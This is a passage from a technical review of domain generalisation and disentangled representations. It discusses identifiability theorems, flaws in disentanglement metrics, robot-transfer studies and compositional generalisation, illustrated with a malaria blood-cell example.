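$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p^*(x)}\big\|\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]-\tilde{\mathbb{E}}^*[y\mid x]\big\|^2\;\le\;\sigma^4\,B_{f^{-1}}^4\,B_g^2\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p(s,v)}\big\|\nabla\log\tfrac{\tilde p(s,v)}{p(s,v)}\big\|^2 .$$

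Here $\sigma^2$ is the image noise, $B_{f^{-1}}$ and $B_g$ limit how steeply $f^{-1}$ and $g$ can change, and $p$ and $\tilde p$ are the distributions of the latent variables in the old and new domains. With little noise, an image almost determines its $s$ and $v$, so it hardly matters how common those values are. With more noise, a blurred mark might be a parasite or dirt, and the better guess depends on how common parasites and dirt are.

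The last factor, the *Fisher divergence*, measures how much the domain changes. If only the mean tint changes, by $\delta$ standard deviations, the divergence equals $\delta^2$, so doubling the shift quadruples the bound. If the new domain contains combinations of $s$ and $v$ that had zero probability in training, the bound becomes infinite.

To reduce that risk, a version called CSG-ind predicts with $p(s)\,p(v)$ in place of $p(s,v)$, which removes the training correlation between $s$ and $v$ and treats every pairing of familiar values as possible. A third version, CSG-DA, estimates the new domain's $p(s,v)$ from unlabelled images.

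In the main simulated test, the training images showed the digit 0 shifted about five pixels to the left and the digit 1 about five to the right. The test images were either centred or shifted at random around the centre. The table also includes two of the four styles in PACS.

| Method | Centred digits | Randomly shifted digits | PACS, art | PACS, cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.9% | 47.8% | 88.1% | 77.9% |
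| CSG | 81.4% | 61.7% | 88.5% | 84.4% |
| CSG-ind | 82.6% | 62.3% | 88.6% | 84.6% |
| CSG-DA (uses test images) | 97.6% | 72.0% | 88.8% | 84.7% |

Ordinary training did worse than guessing between the two digits, which suggests that it had relied on position. CSG did much better on the digits and gained nearly seven points on cartoons, but almost nothing on art. A version that treated $s$ and $v$ as one variable did worse than CSG in every test, which is evidence that the split itself helps. CSG-ind, the version with the better theoretical bound, improved on plain CSG by at most about one point in these tests.

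### A hidden common cause

In *Latent Causal Invariant Model*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) use nearly the same model, called LaCIM, but attribute the correlation between $s$ and $v$ to a hidden common cause. For example, if someone photographs dogs on sunny mornings and cats on snowy evenings, the time and weather of the outing link the animal to the background. The pattern of outings may differ between domains, but the way animals and backgrounds produce images and labels stays the same.

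LaCIM's theorem assumes additive noise and invertible functions, as CSG does, and a common cause with $R$ possible values. Given the common cause, $s$ and $v$ are independent and follow the kind of distributions that Khemakhem and colleagues use. The theorem also requires at least $R$ domains that differ enough in how they link $s$ and $v$. Under these conditions, LaCIM recovers the coordinates of $s$ unmixed with $v$, up to reordering and stretching.

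These conditions are hard to meet even in the same paper's experiments. Two of the three data sets had only two domains, so the hidden cause could take at most two values. The counting condition would then allow only one Gaussian coordinate in each block if that coordinate's mean and spread both change.

At test time, LaCIM searches for the codes that let its decoder best reproduce the new image, then predicts the label from $s$. Sun and colleagues compared it with several other methods on images of cats and dogs against grass or snow, coloured digits, and brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, mild impairment or neither. The "undivided" model is LaCIM without the split between $s$ and $v$.

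| Method | Animals, 8 domains | Animals, 14 domains | Coloured digits | Brain scans, domains by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.3% | 59.3% | 91.9% | 62.1% |
| DIVA | 58.8% | 58.1% | 86.1% | 61.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.4% | 62.8% | 92.9% | 62.2% |
| Undivided model | 60.4% | 64.3% | 93.6% | 62.7% |
| LaCIM | 63.2% | 66.4% | 96.6% | 63.8% |

LaCIM had the highest accuracy throughout, and its lead of one to three points over the undivided model is the best estimate of what the split contributed. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about two points for LaCIM on the animals. DIVA did worse than ordinary training in all four columns.

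Sun and colleagues also made 120 images by placing the animal from one photograph into the scene from another. This tests the separation more directly, because changing the scene should not affect a model that relies only on the animal. The task had two possible answers, and LaCIM scored 55% while the other methods scored 49% or 50%. Random guessing would fairly often get at least 55% of 120 images right, so this result provides little evidence that LaCIM had isolated the animal.

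### What the 2026 theorems relax

**Independence.** Style often depends on content. For example, an object's shape affects how light falls on it. In *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replace statistical independence with the condition that small changes in content and style must alter the decoder's output image in perpendicular directions. With this condition and domain variability, they recover both content and style from unpaired domains.

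Stain colour probably violates the perpendicularity condition, because making the stain pinker changes every pixel of a cell, including those that show the parasite. Timilsina and colleagues prove that such overlap can let content leak into the style code but doesn't affect recovery of the content. A classifier that uses only the content code therefore doesn't benefit from perpendicularity, and its guarantee depends on domain variability.

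In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) define a factor using a stronger version of this condition. Each factor must change the image in a direction perpendicular to the effects of all the others. They prove that unlabelled images then determine the factors, provided that the decoder is very smooth and no effect appears only when several factors change together. If the factors are independent, the theorem allows at most one to be Gaussian, so it still can't distinguish two Gaussian factors from a rotation of them.

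When factors are dependent, every combination of their values must still be possible. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a ball on a field. Changing the ball's horizontal and vertical positions moves it in perpendicular directions, but so does changing its distance and angle from the centre. On a rectangular field, every horizontal position can occur with every vertical one, but the greatest distances occur only at angles that point towards the corners, so of these two pairs, only horizontal and vertical position meet the requirement. In the malaria data, a tint that appears only in healthy patients never occurs with a parasite, so the requirement may fail.

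In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what can be recovered without labels, domains or a special form of decoder. They compare the sets of latent variables that affect different groups of observed variables. If one group depends on tint alone and another on both tint and the parasite, they can separate tint, which the groups share, from the parasite, which affects only the second. Their method favours decoders in which each latent variable affects few observed variables.

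This works better for measurements with fixed meanings than for photographs. A parasite can appear almost anywhere in a cell, so across the collection, nearly every pixel depends on both the parasite and the tint. The sets of pixels they affect are then almost identical, so comparing them reveals little.

The near-identifiability result of Nelson and colleagues allows codes from separate runs to differ by a tolerance proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$, where $L$ measures how much the decoder distorts local distances. Reducing the distortion from 4% to 1% only halves this tolerance. Nelson and colleagues also applied independent component analysis to the codes of a large model of cell microscopy images. They report that this separated biological variation from differences between experimental batches and substantially improved generalisation. This application is closer to the malaria problem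 than most tests in this literature.

**Interventions on single variables.** Another approach uses data from experiments that change the latent variables. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that two different interventions on each latent variable are enough to recover all the latent variables, even if nobody knows which variable each intervention changed. Each intervention must target one variable and remove the influence of that variable's causes.

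Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, recover only the block of variables that the experiments changed, so each experiment can change several variables at once. The experiments must together shift the distribution in as many independent directions as the block has variables, and the block must include the causes of everything in it. If a laboratory stains its sickest patients' blood darker, severity is a cause of tint. Experiments that changed only the tint would then fail the second condition, because the block would leave out severity.

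Acartürk and colleagues tested the idea on simulated video of a robot, where successive frames depend on one another and the number of latent variables is unknown. Both conditions violate the theorem's assumptions, yet the learned block kept significant information about the robot's pose. The task was to recover the robot's state, so the result does not show whether a classifier would perform better in a new domain.

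### Checking the assumptions on blood cells

A researcher with the malaria data could check some of these assumptions, but not others.

| Assumption | Can one check it? | Result if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Infection is equally common in all patients | Yes, where diagnoses exist | The parasite becomes part of the changing block |
| Every tint occurs with and without parasites | Roughly, by measuring background colour | Tint can stand in for the parasite |
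| Recolouring preserves the parasite | Roughly, by asking an expert to diagnose recoloured images | The encoder discards evidence for the diagnosis |
| There are enough different patients | Only if one knows how many factors change | Tint can remain in the fixed block |
| Factors are independent within each patient | No, since nobody recorded the factors | The model may mix factors to make its codes independent |
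| A noise-free image has only one possible code | No | The best prediction depends on how common each code is |

A good fit to the training data does not confirm the assumptions in the last two rows. A model that wrongly assumes independence can still reproduce the images well using independent codes, which exist even when the true factors are dependent. A poor fit is more informative, but it could also come from too small a network or too little training. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that such assumptions can rarely be verified, and that most guarantees fail under even mild violations.

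Tint entering the semantic code is the failure that matters most for prediction. Accuracy may then fall for a new patient while staying high for all the training patients. Testing on more patients with known diagnoses can reveal this failure, but not which assumption caused it.

### Inputs outside the training distribution

Now suppose that every assumption holds and that training has found a perfect solution. Let $s$ be the parasite signal, with an infected cell whenever $s$ is positive, and let all training patients have a tint $v$ between 0 and 1. Two encoders could compute

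$$h_1(x)=s,\qquad h_2(x)=s+\max(0,\,v-1)^3 .$$

The two encoders give identical codes for every training image, so they have the same reconstruction error, label loss, KL penalty and score on any probe. The second encoder is smooth, and its code together with $v$ still determines $s$. For a new patient with a tint of 2, however, it adds 1 to every semantic code. If $s$ is a standard Gaussian, a classifier that checks the sign of the code would then wrongly call 34% of that patient's cells infected, whereas it would make no errors with the first encoder.

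The encoders differ only on images that have zero probability in training, so a theorem about the training distribution cannot give a reason to prefer $h_1$. More images from the same patients would not help. Choosing between the encoders requires either an assumption about how the encoder behaves beyond its training range or data from patients with darker skin.

Some theorems include such an assumption. Simon and colleagues require the decoder to be real-analytic, and the exact values of such a function on any small region determine it everywhere. This would rule out the second encoder. But a trained network only approximates the true function, and two analytic functions that nearly agree on one region can differ greatly outside it. Many networks also aren't analytic.

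Kong and colleagues avoid the problem by including unlabelled images from the target domain in training. Their guarantee covers every domain used in training, so it applies to domain adaptation but not to a patient whose images arrive after training, which is the case domain generalisation is meant to handle. LaCIM avoids using its trained encoder on new images, but its search relies on a decoder trained only on training codes.

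CSG's bound comes closest to a guarantee for an unseen domain. It covers new frequencies and correlations among values of $s$ and $v$ that were already possible in training, and it assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly. In the shifted-digit experiment, the training zeros were shifted left by a mean of five pixels, with a standard deviation of one. A centred zero was possible, but only about one zero in 3.5 million would be that close to the centre, and the original collection has about 6,000 training zeros. CSG's 81% on centred digits therefore depended on how its networks extrapolated to positions that were almost certainly absent from training, which the bound does not address.

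## Do representations that score as more disentangled do better under shift?

The theorems on recovering latent variables describe a perfectly trained model, and real networks fall short of this to varying degrees. Researchers can therefore train many encoders, measure how well each one separates the factors, and check whether those that separate them better lead to fewer errors after a shift. These measurements require the true value of every factor, so most such studies use simulated images, where the researchers set those values.

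### Three disentanglement scores

Eastwood and Williams proposed a widely used score, *DCI*, in 2018. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One fits a predictor for each of the $K$ factors and records how much coordinate $i$ of the code contributes to predicting factor $j$. Call this importance $R_{ij}$. Locatello and colleagues, for example, used boosted decision trees fitted to 10,000 examples. The disentanglement part is

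$$
D=\sum_i w_i\Big(1+\sum_j p_{ij}\log_K p_{ij}\Big),\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}},
$$

where the weight $w_i$ is coordinate $i$'s share of all the importance. The bracket is 1 if a coordinate helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns of $R$, so it is high when each factor depends on a single coordinate. Informativeness is the predictors' accuracy. As with any probe, it depends partly on the choice of predictor, as *DCI-ES* (2022) points out.

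With two factors, a coordinate with 90% of its importance for one and 10% for the other scores 0.53, so even a small dependence on a second factor lowers the score considerably. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to this use of entropy and constructs a representation that meets its own criterion for disentanglement but scores only 0.6.

For blood cells, harmless and harmful mixing can also get the same score. Suppose the factors are parasite, hue and brightness, and the code has three equally important coordinates. If one coordinate holds the parasite and the other two each mix hue and brightness equally, $D$ is 0.58, even though the semantic and domain blocks are perfectly separate. $D$ is also 0.58 if one coordinate holds brightness and the other two each mix parasite and hue equally, which combines the semantic factor with a domain factor.

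The *mutual information gap* (MIG) compares, for each true factor $t_j$, the two coordinates that carry the most information about it:

$$
\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_j\frac{I(z_{\text{best}};t_j)-I(z_{\text{second}};t_j)}{H(t_j)} .
$$

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) gives an example with images of squares and circles, each equally often blue and yellow. The representation's first coordinate is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and randomly 0 or 1 for the rest. The second coordinate is pure noise. The first matches shape and colour 75% of the time each, which gives 0.189 bits of information about each. The second gives none, so the MIG is 0.189.

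The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each factor with a different coordinate and chooses the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average correlation:

$$
\mathrm{MCC}=\frac1K\max_{\pi}\sum_j\big|\mathrm{corr}(t_j,z_{\pi(j)})\big| .
$$

The MCC is 1 if the code contains the factors themselves, in any order and on any scale. Rotating two uncorrelated factors of equal variance by 45 degrees makes every correlation 0.71 in absolute value, so the MCC is 0.71.

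### Faults in the scores

In the example with squares and circles, suppose the second coordinate stops being noise and matches shape 70% of the time. The code is now closer to a separated one, because the first coordinate only has to lose its information about shape to complete the separation. But the gap for shape shrinks from 0.189 to 0.070, and the average MIG falls to 0.129. Mahon and colleagues attribute this to MIG, DCI and similar scores allowing one coordinate to represent several factors. MCC avoids this by matching each coordinate to at most one factor.

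The other fault they identify affects scores that examine coordinates one at a time, such as MIG. These scores cannot detect when two coordinates together determine a factor but neither carries any information about it alone. For example, whether two coordinates have the same sign might reveal the hospital, even though neither coordinate does so by itself.

They propose two replacements. *Single-neuron classification* measures how accurately a factor can be predicted from its matched coordinate alone. *Neuron knockout* measures how much accuracy a neural network loses when that coordinate is removed. For a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a heavier KL penalty, trained on images of simple 3D shapes, a network using the whole code predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy. Removing the matched coordinate lowered accuracy by only 8 points, and using it alone gave about 20% accuracy. Most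 of the information about each factor was therefore available elsewhere in the code, although the method was designed to prevent this. Of the scores they compared, single-neuron classification correlated best with accuracy on novel combinations.

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built codes with known properties by hand, so a misleading score could not be due to failed training. They focused mainly on MCC, the disentanglement part of DCI, and $R^2$, which is the share of the factors' variance that a regression on the code explains. Of the 62 papers they reviewed on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, 25 used MCC, nine used $R^2$ and two used DCI.

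Their first result concerns correlated factors. The table applies their formulas to two factors and adds the 45-degree rotation, whose coordinates are the sum and difference of the factors. Within each column, the encoder is fixed and only the correlation in the data changes.

| Correlation between the factors | MCC if each coordinate adds half of the other factor | MCC if both coordinates hold the sum | MCC for the sum and the difference |
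|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

In the middle case the two coordinates are identical, so no predictor could recover both factors, but the MCC still reaches 0.97. A researcher who measures MCC on training data in which dark cells mostly have parasites could wrongly conclude that the encoder separates the two factors. The last column shows that correlation can also lower the score, depending on the kind of mixing. DCI can be too low when factors are correlated. Joshi and colleagues found that it drops close to zero for moderately mixed codes that still contain all the information.

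A high disentanglement score can also hide missing factors. DCI's disentanglement score stayed perfect when a code had lost nine of its ten factors, because a factor that no coordinate predicts gets no weight. MCC, which scores only matched pairs, also stayed perfect. A code that recorded only tint could therefore get a perfect score and be useless for diagnosis. DCI's informativeness score would reveal the loss, which is a reason to report all three DCI scores.

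Extra coordinates also distort the scores. DCI for a thoroughly mixed code rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to ten times the number of factors. MCC can be high even for random numbers, because it uses the best of many chance correlations. It averaged 0.83 for a code unrelated to the images when there were half as many coordinates as samples. Joshi and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect, $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$ for $m$ coordinates and $n$ samples. The bound depends much more on $n$ than on $m$, so collecting more labelled samples should help more than shrinking the code. They recommend reporting the score of a random code alongside every result.

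$R^2$ was the most reliable of the three metrics when factors were correlated or codes were random. But rotating a code doesn't change its $R^2$, so $R^2$ measures whether the code contains the factors, not whether it separates them.

### When the training factors are correlated

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, explain why factors are harder to separate when they are correlated. Their example is height and foot length: taller people tend to have longer feet, though one can imagine the two varying independently. An ordinary variational autoencoder has a prior with independent coordinates. If one coordinate held height and another held foot length, the model would often generate tall people with tiny feet, who hardly ever occur in the data. The model can match the data better by mixing the two factors.

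They prove that when the prior has independent coordinates but the true factors are dependent, only an entangled model can match the data exactly, provided a smooth invertible map can turn one distribution into the other. Locatello and colleagues had already shown that when the factors are independent, an entangled model can fit the data as well as a disentangled one.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained 4,260 models on images in which one pair of factors was correlated. Most of the models were of the six kinds that Locatello and colleagues had tested. In one dataset, larger objects appeared at larger viewing angles, with values scattered around a line. A narrower scatter means a stronger correlation. The entanglement score below is higher when two factors are harder to separate.

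| Width of the scatter, relative to the range of values | Entanglement of size and viewing angle | Median for the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No correlation | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The increase was smaller in two other collections, from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. When the correlation was strong, one coordinate typically followed the line along which size and angle rise together, and another recorded deviations from it, much like the sum and the difference in the earlier table. The remaining factors stayed fairly separate, so a score averaged over all factors did not reveal the problem. Likewise, a model of blood cells could mix tint with the parasite and still score well on average because it separates cell shape from focus.

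Träuble and colleagues then examined the model with the best DCI score among the 180 trained with the strongest correlation. It correctly reconstructed images of large objects at small angles, a combination with practically zero probability in training. In the space of the two mixed coordinates, lines of equal size and lines of equal angle formed a tilted grid over the training codes, and the codes of the new images extended this grid. This is evidence against the claim that separation is necessary, at least for encoding unseen combinations. It is weaker evidence about prediction, because the experiment did not test whether a classifier trained on the correlated codes would classify the new ones correctly.

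They also tested two ways to undo the mixing. The first uses a few labels after training to find the two mixed coordinates and replace them with a linear regression's predictions of the two factors. With 100 labelled images, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. The regression can fail if the mixture involves more than two coordinates or if a factor has no natural order, such as colour category, though a neural network can help in those cases. This repair looks like little work for the malaria data, since someone could measure the background tint of 100 diagnosed cells.

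The second repair uses pairs of training images that differ in one factor, with no label for which one. The method estimates which coordinates stayed the same within a pair and replaces the two images' values there with their average. A coordinate that mixes size with angle changes whenever either one does, so it can be shared in fewer pairs. Models trained this way often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation was. The pairs preserved the correlation, because the changed factor's new value came from the range that the other factor allowed. Such *weak supervision* is easy to arrange in a simulator and sometimes possible with video. For blood cells, it would require two images of the same cell with only the stain changed.

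### A robot arm with new colours and real photographs

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, tested how a shift affects predictions. They rendered a million images of a robot finger next to a cube. Seven factors describe each image: three joint angles, the cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its colour. Some of these factors are correlated because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. They also took 1,809 photographs of the real robot and recorded the same factors.

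The researchers trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half of them with pairs of images that differed in one factor. High disentanglement seemed possible only with the pairs, and 29% of the models trained on them scored above 99% on DCI. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained predictors to predict the factors from its representation. They tested these predictors by varying the cube's colour or replacing the rendered images with photographs, and measured the error on the factors other than colour.

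The study separates two situations that a single test accuracy would combine. In the first, the encoder has seen every colour but the predictor has not. For instance, the predictor trains only on red cubes and is tested on seven other colours. In the second, the images are new to the encoder as well.

| Test images | New to the encoder? | Link between disentanglement and lower error |
|---|---|---|
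| Colours withheld from the predictor only | No | Strong with boosted trees, mild with neural networks |
| Four colours withheld from both | Yes | Weaker, but still noticeable with boosted trees |
| Photographs of the real robot | Yes | Minor at best |

A small calculation shows why separation can help in the first row. Let $s$ be the cube's position and $v$ its colour, and suppose an entangled code holds $a=(s-v)/\sqrt2$ and $b=(s+v)/\sqrt2$. If every training cube has the same colour $v_0$, the rules

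$$
s=\sqrt2\,a+v_0,\qquad s=\sqrt2\,b-v_0,\qquad s=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}
$$

all fit perfectly. When the colour changes to $v_1$, the first rule is wrong by $v_1-v_0$, the second is wrong by the same amount in the other direction, and the third stays correct. If the code holds $s$ and $v$ separately, the colour coordinate never varies in training, so a tree cannot use it and predicts from $s$.

Each split in a decision tree uses one coordinate, so trees tend towards the first two rules when the code is mixed. A neural network can combine coordinates, and Dittadi and colleagues say this is why it depends less on disentanglement. In their tests, neural networks seemed to benefit only when disentanglement was very high. DCI is also usually computed with boosted trees, so part of the strong correlation may arise because DCI favours representations that suit trees.

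According to the study's abstract, disentanglement is a good predictor of performance outside the training distribution. This holds mainly in the first situation, which matters less for a clinic, because when a new patient's stain has an unfamiliar shade, that shade is also missing from the encoder's training data.

Adding random noise to the input images during training mattered more when images were new to the encoder. Half of the models were trained this way, with noise partly designed to resemble the uneven lighting in the photographs. The noise clearly reduced errors on new colours and on photographs, but made no difference when the colours were already in the encoder's training data. With noise, predictors located the real cube to within 5% of the range on each axis without any training on photographs.

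### Robot agents that act on the representations

Reading a cube's position from a code is simpler than moving a finger to it. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, used the same images to train 240 encoders, half of them on pairs of images. They then trained 11,520 agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Each agent received a frozen encoder's output and the joint angles and velocities. Some agents learned to reach the cube, and others learned to push it to a target.

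In the reaching task, some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with success on colours that were in the encoder's training data but not the agent's. None correlated with success on colours absent from both. The weak correlations could have arisen because more disentangled representations also tend to be more informative. To check, the researchers predicted each encoder's success from that of the five encoders closest to it in informativeness, then subtracted the prediction from its actual success. The difference did not correlate with disentanglement. Results for pushing were similar.

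The agents' networks had no built-in tendency to use only a few coordinates, so they might have been unable to exploit a disentangled code. The researchers therefore trained half of the agents with a penalty on the first-layer weights, which reduces a network's reliance on coordinates it does not need. The penalty improved generalisation overall, but more disentangled codes still gave no clear advantage.

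A simple test predicted the agents' success much better. The researchers trained a small network to read the factors from the code and measured its error under the same kind of shift that the agent would face. Agents tended to generalise when their encoders did well on this test, and the relation was strongest for colours new to the encoder. Training such a network took about a thousandth of the computation needed to train an agent to reach the cube, so the test is a practical way to choose an encoder.

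Träuble and colleagues also ran agents on the real robot without further training. They chose 50 whose encoders had scored well in a test on real photographs, and about 80% of these brought the finger within 5 cm of green and blue cubes. Choosing encoders this way requires some labelled photographs from the new domain, which a clinic would not have for a patient it has never seen. A version of the test using only simulated images with new colours also predicted success on the real robot. The equivalent for malaria would be to keep a few patients out of the encoder's training and choose the encoder that works best on them.

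### Why the correlations do not show that separation helps

The encoders in these studies differ in more than disentanglement. A stronger KL penalty changes how the factors are arranged and limits how much information the code can hold. Dittadi and colleagues varied both this penalty and the number of coordinates, and a code with 50 coordinates has more capacity than one with ten. Half of their models also learned from pairs, so a correlation across all the models may partly reflect the effect of training on pairs.

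Such common causes can produce a correlation of the size these studies report. Suppose an encoder's disentanglement score and its accuracy after a shift each equal its informativeness plus independent noise, and all three sources of variation have the same variance. The score and the accuracy then have a correlation of 0.5 across encoders, although raising the score without changing the informativeness would not improve accuracy. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), for instance, reports a correlation of 0.63 between DCI and accuracy, but finds that methods designed to disentangle did no better than others outside the training distribution.

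Adjusting for informativeness, as in the robot-agent study, can hide a real benefit of separation. If separation makes factors easier for a network to read, it raises measured informativeness, and the adjustment removes that gain. The study's result is therefore better evidence that separation has no further benefit once the factors are equally easy to read than that it has no benefit at all.

The problem also affects larger pretrained models. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) fine-tuned several vision transformers, a common kind of image network, on images in which each shape appeared in only two colours. It measured disentanglement by altering one property inside the network and checking whether the output changed to match. More disentangled models performed better in every comparison. But the models ranged from a randomly initialised network to CLIP, which learned from a huge set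 of captioned images. Better pretraining could improve both disentanglement and accuracy without either causing the other.

A cleaner experiment would rotate the code of one trained encoder and train a new predictor on the result. The rotation changes how the factors are arranged, but not the information, capacity or training history. Ordinary linear regression can undo the rotation, so if the training codes vary in every direction, it makes the same predictions on all images, familiar or new. DCI and MCC can therefore fall sharply without any change in error. The predictions of boosted trees may change, so separation could matter for them.

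This argument applies to predictors that use the whole code, as the predictors and agents in both robot studies did. DIVA predicts from the semantic block alone, so a rotation that mixed tint with the parasite would harm it. Neither robot study removed anything from its codes, so their correlations do not measure how much separation helps when a model discards the domain variable.

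## Do disentangled models cope with unseen combinations of familiar factors?

Suppose the training images include both pale and dark cells, but parasites appear only in the pale ones. A new patient then has parasites in dark cells. If an encoder represents parasite and tint separately, it should encode this new combination using values it has already seen, and a classifier that uses only the parasite part of the code should still detect the parasite. Researchers can test this with simulated images by withholding chosen combinations from training.

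### How much is missing from training

The difficulty of the test depends on how many combinations researchers withhold from training. One common dataset, dSprites, contains white squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in size, angle and position.

| Level | What training lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One combination | A single setting of all the factors | Squares of one size, at one angle and one position |
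| A range of combinations | Every image that pairs certain values of two or more factors | Squares anywhere in the right half |
| New values | Some values of a factor altogether | Any shape in the right half |

In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues report that their 2021 study got opposite results on the first two levels. Variational autoencoders with highly disentangled codes could reconstruct a single missing combination but failed when a whole range was missing. A model can interpolate a single missing square from close neighbours in training, one step to the left or a few degrees round, but a square deep in the right half has no close neighbours when that whole range is missing. The malaria example belongs in the second row, because the training data contain no dark infected cells. Some earlier reports of success may have come from tests that withheld very little.

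*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* reports the broadest early test, covering 17 approaches and more than 2,000 trained models. Some approaches learned from unlabelled images or pairs of images, others from labels, and a few started from networks pretrained on large photograph collections. Each model trained on about 30% of the possible images, then predicted every factor in the rest. One test withheld a corner of the space of combinations, another values at regular intervals within each factor's range, and a third all values above a threshold.

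Models generally did worse on these tests than on a random split, and the drop was largest on photographs of a real robot arm. The main exception was Shapes3D, a dataset of images of a coloured object in a coloured room, where models partly succeeded except on values beyond the training range. The floor, wall and object are mostly in the same places in every Shapes3D image, so a network can find the wall's colour from a fixed patch of pixels.

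The researchers also withheld values of one factor at a time. Predictions of that factor moved towards its training average. For example, if the training data had only small and medium hearts, the models underestimated the size of a large one. Predictions of the other factors stayed nearly as accurate as on a random split, though they varied more. This is encouraging for the malaria classifier, because misjudging an unfamiliar tint doesn't matter as long as it still detects the parasite. But the researchers never withheld shapes, because shapes have no natural order, and shape was the hardest factor in other tests.

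### Does the encoder fail, or the decoder?

The 2021 study evaluated models by their reconstructions. A reconstruction can be bad because the encoder gave the image the wrong code, or because the decoder produced the wrong image from a correct code. Only the encoder's errors can affect a classifier like DIVA's, which doesn't use the decoder for prediction.

Mahon and colleagues therefore tested the codes directly. They picked one shape and one size, withheld every image that had both, and trained an autoencoder on the rest. They then trained a small neural network to predict the factors from the codes and tested it on the withheld images. The table gives their results for the β-VAE, averaged over several choices of shape and size. They adjusted the scores so that 0% means no better than chance.

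| Collection | Factor predicted | Random split | Novel combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Shape | 82% | 0% |
| dSprites | Size | 66% | 62% |
| Shapes3D | Shape | 96% | 33% |
| Shapes3D | Size | 97% | 68% |
| MPI3D (robot arm) | Shape | 91% | 89% |
| MPI3D (robot arm) | Size | 77% | 4% |

On dSprites the network still predicted size but failed completely to predict shape, while on the robot images it predicted shape but not size. A supervised method that uses labels to give each factor its own group of coordinates did no better, and its score on dSprites shapes fell from 99.7% to 0%.

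These scores may exaggerate the encoder's errors. The predictor was also trained without the withheld pair, so it could have learned that objects of a certain size are never square, even if the encoder stored size and shape separately. Mahon and colleagues think this unlikely because a linear classifier, which cannot represent such a specific rule, did even worse. This is weak evidence, since the linear classifier was much less accurate than the neural network on dSprites even when no combinations were withheld (46% against 89%, averaged over all factors). A predictor given only the shape coordinates could not have learned the rule.

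Montero and colleagues answered more of the question in 2022. They first trained their models to combine two images, to ensure that the models were disentangled. For example, given a square, a heart and an instruction to copy the heart's shape, the model had to draw a heart with the square's position and angle. The models they examined typically had disentanglement scores above 0.95. The training data excluded squares in the right half of the image in dSprites, pill-shaped objects in blue and purple hues in Shapes3D, and cylinders in half of the vertical range in MPI3D.

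The models reconstructed the withheld images badly, usually with the right position or colour but the wrong shape. A square on the right might come out as an ellipse on the right. The encoder also wrongly placed withheld images close to the codes of familiar combinations, though the displacement was smaller on the robot images. Training the encoder directly on the true factor values didn't fix this. The problem also remained when the researchers trained a model on all the images, froze its decoder and retrained the encoder without the withheld ones, so that any new errors had to come from the encoder.

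The same models succeeded on other pairs of factors, combining floor and wall colours that had never occurred together and putting familiar objects in front of backgrounds they had never appeared with. Montero and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the two factors *interact*. Floor and wall colour affect different pixels, so a model can learn each from its own part of the image, but shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the model must also learn how they combine. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the floor-and-wall test withheld about a sixteenth of the combinations and the pill test about an eighth. If this explanation is right, the malaria classifier will probably have trouble with unseen combinations of stain and infection, since the stain colours the same pixels that show the parasite.

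Encoder errors are not inevitable, though. Tonnaer, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations*, tested a definition of disentanglement based on symmetry. Under this definition, changing a factor, such as an object's rotation, must transform that factor's part of the code in a matching linear way and leave the rest unchanged. In tests on images of an arrow, with increasingly large sets of combinations withheld from training, the encoder could give unseen combinations fairly accurate codes if training covered enough of the others, but the decoder still drew them poorly. Tonnaer concludes that how successful such a model appears depends partly on whether one examines its codes or its images.

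### A decoder given perfectly separated coordinates

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, removed the encoder from the problem. They gave a network a horizontal coordinate $x$ and a vertical coordinate $y$, encoded by separate units, and trained it to draw one bright spot at that position in an $N\times N$ image. Training covered a square ring of positions and left out a large square in the centre. Every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ occurred in training, so each central position was an unseen combination of familiar values.

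The networks largely failed in the centre of the missing square, where they drew several spots instead of one. Liang and colleagues tried four ways of encoding the coordinates, including one unit per position and a pair of units whose activity rose with $x$ and $y$. They also tried convolutional and fully connected networks. Some encodings let the network draw spots just inside the square's edge, but none worked across the whole square.

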